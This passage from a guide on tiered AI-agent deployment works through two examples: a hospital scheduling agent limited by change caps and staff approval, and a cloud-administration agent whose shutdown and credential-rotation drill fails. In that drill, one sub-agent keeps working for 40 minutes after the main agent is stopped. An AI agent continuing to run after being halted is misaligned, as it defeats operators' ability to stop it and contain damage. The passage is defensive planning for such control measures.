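The agent belongs at level 3, because a message from a cancer clinic can reveal a diagnosis if it goes to the wrong person, and restoring the calendar doesn't help a patient who has already missed an urgent scan. The hospital limits the agent to one clinic and 30 changes an hour. Staff must approve moves of urgent appointments, and messages contain only a time and a phone number.

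The clinic has 200 appointments a day and a calendar that runs 60 days ahead. Without the cap, a faulty agent could change all 12,000 appointments before anyone noticed, and calling the patients at five minutes each would take 1,000 hours. With the cap, if staff notice after two hours and take 15 minutes to revoke the agent's access, it can make at most 90 wrong changes. Calling those patients would take seven and a half hours, and staff could start with the ones due the next morning.

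The hospital doesn't have to replace its old equipment or rehearse a full rebuild before it starts using this agent. It should do both because of the risk of ransomware, but delaying a tightly limited scheduling agent until both are done would make patients wait longer without making them much safer.

### An agent that administers cloud systems

Suppose a software company wants an agent to manage its 300 cloud servers. The agent would create and delete servers, change network rules and issue credentials to other programs. This is a level 4 agent. The company fails its first drill in three ways.

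Staff stop the main agent in six minutes, but one of its sub-agents keeps working for another 40. They then have to replace the 1,200 credentials the agent could reach. Scripts replace 1,150 of them in 50 minutes. The other 50 take half an hour each, so a team of five needs another five hours and misses the four-hour limit. The rebuild also stalls because the password for the company's stored server images is in the secret store, which the drill assumes is lost.

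The company can still let the agent work at level 2 in a separate development account with no customer data and no route to the live systems. For the live systems, the agent proposes changes and an engineer approves them. In the meantime, staff build a way to stop all the sub-agents together, automate the rotation of 30 of the 50 difficult credentials, and store the image password offline. The remaining 20 credentials would take the team two hours, so a second drill should finish the rotation in just under three hours.

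Passing that drill would be a reasonable basis for giving the agent control of the live servers, but not of the backups. The rebuild works only because the agent can't touch the backups, so giving it access to them would invalidate the result.
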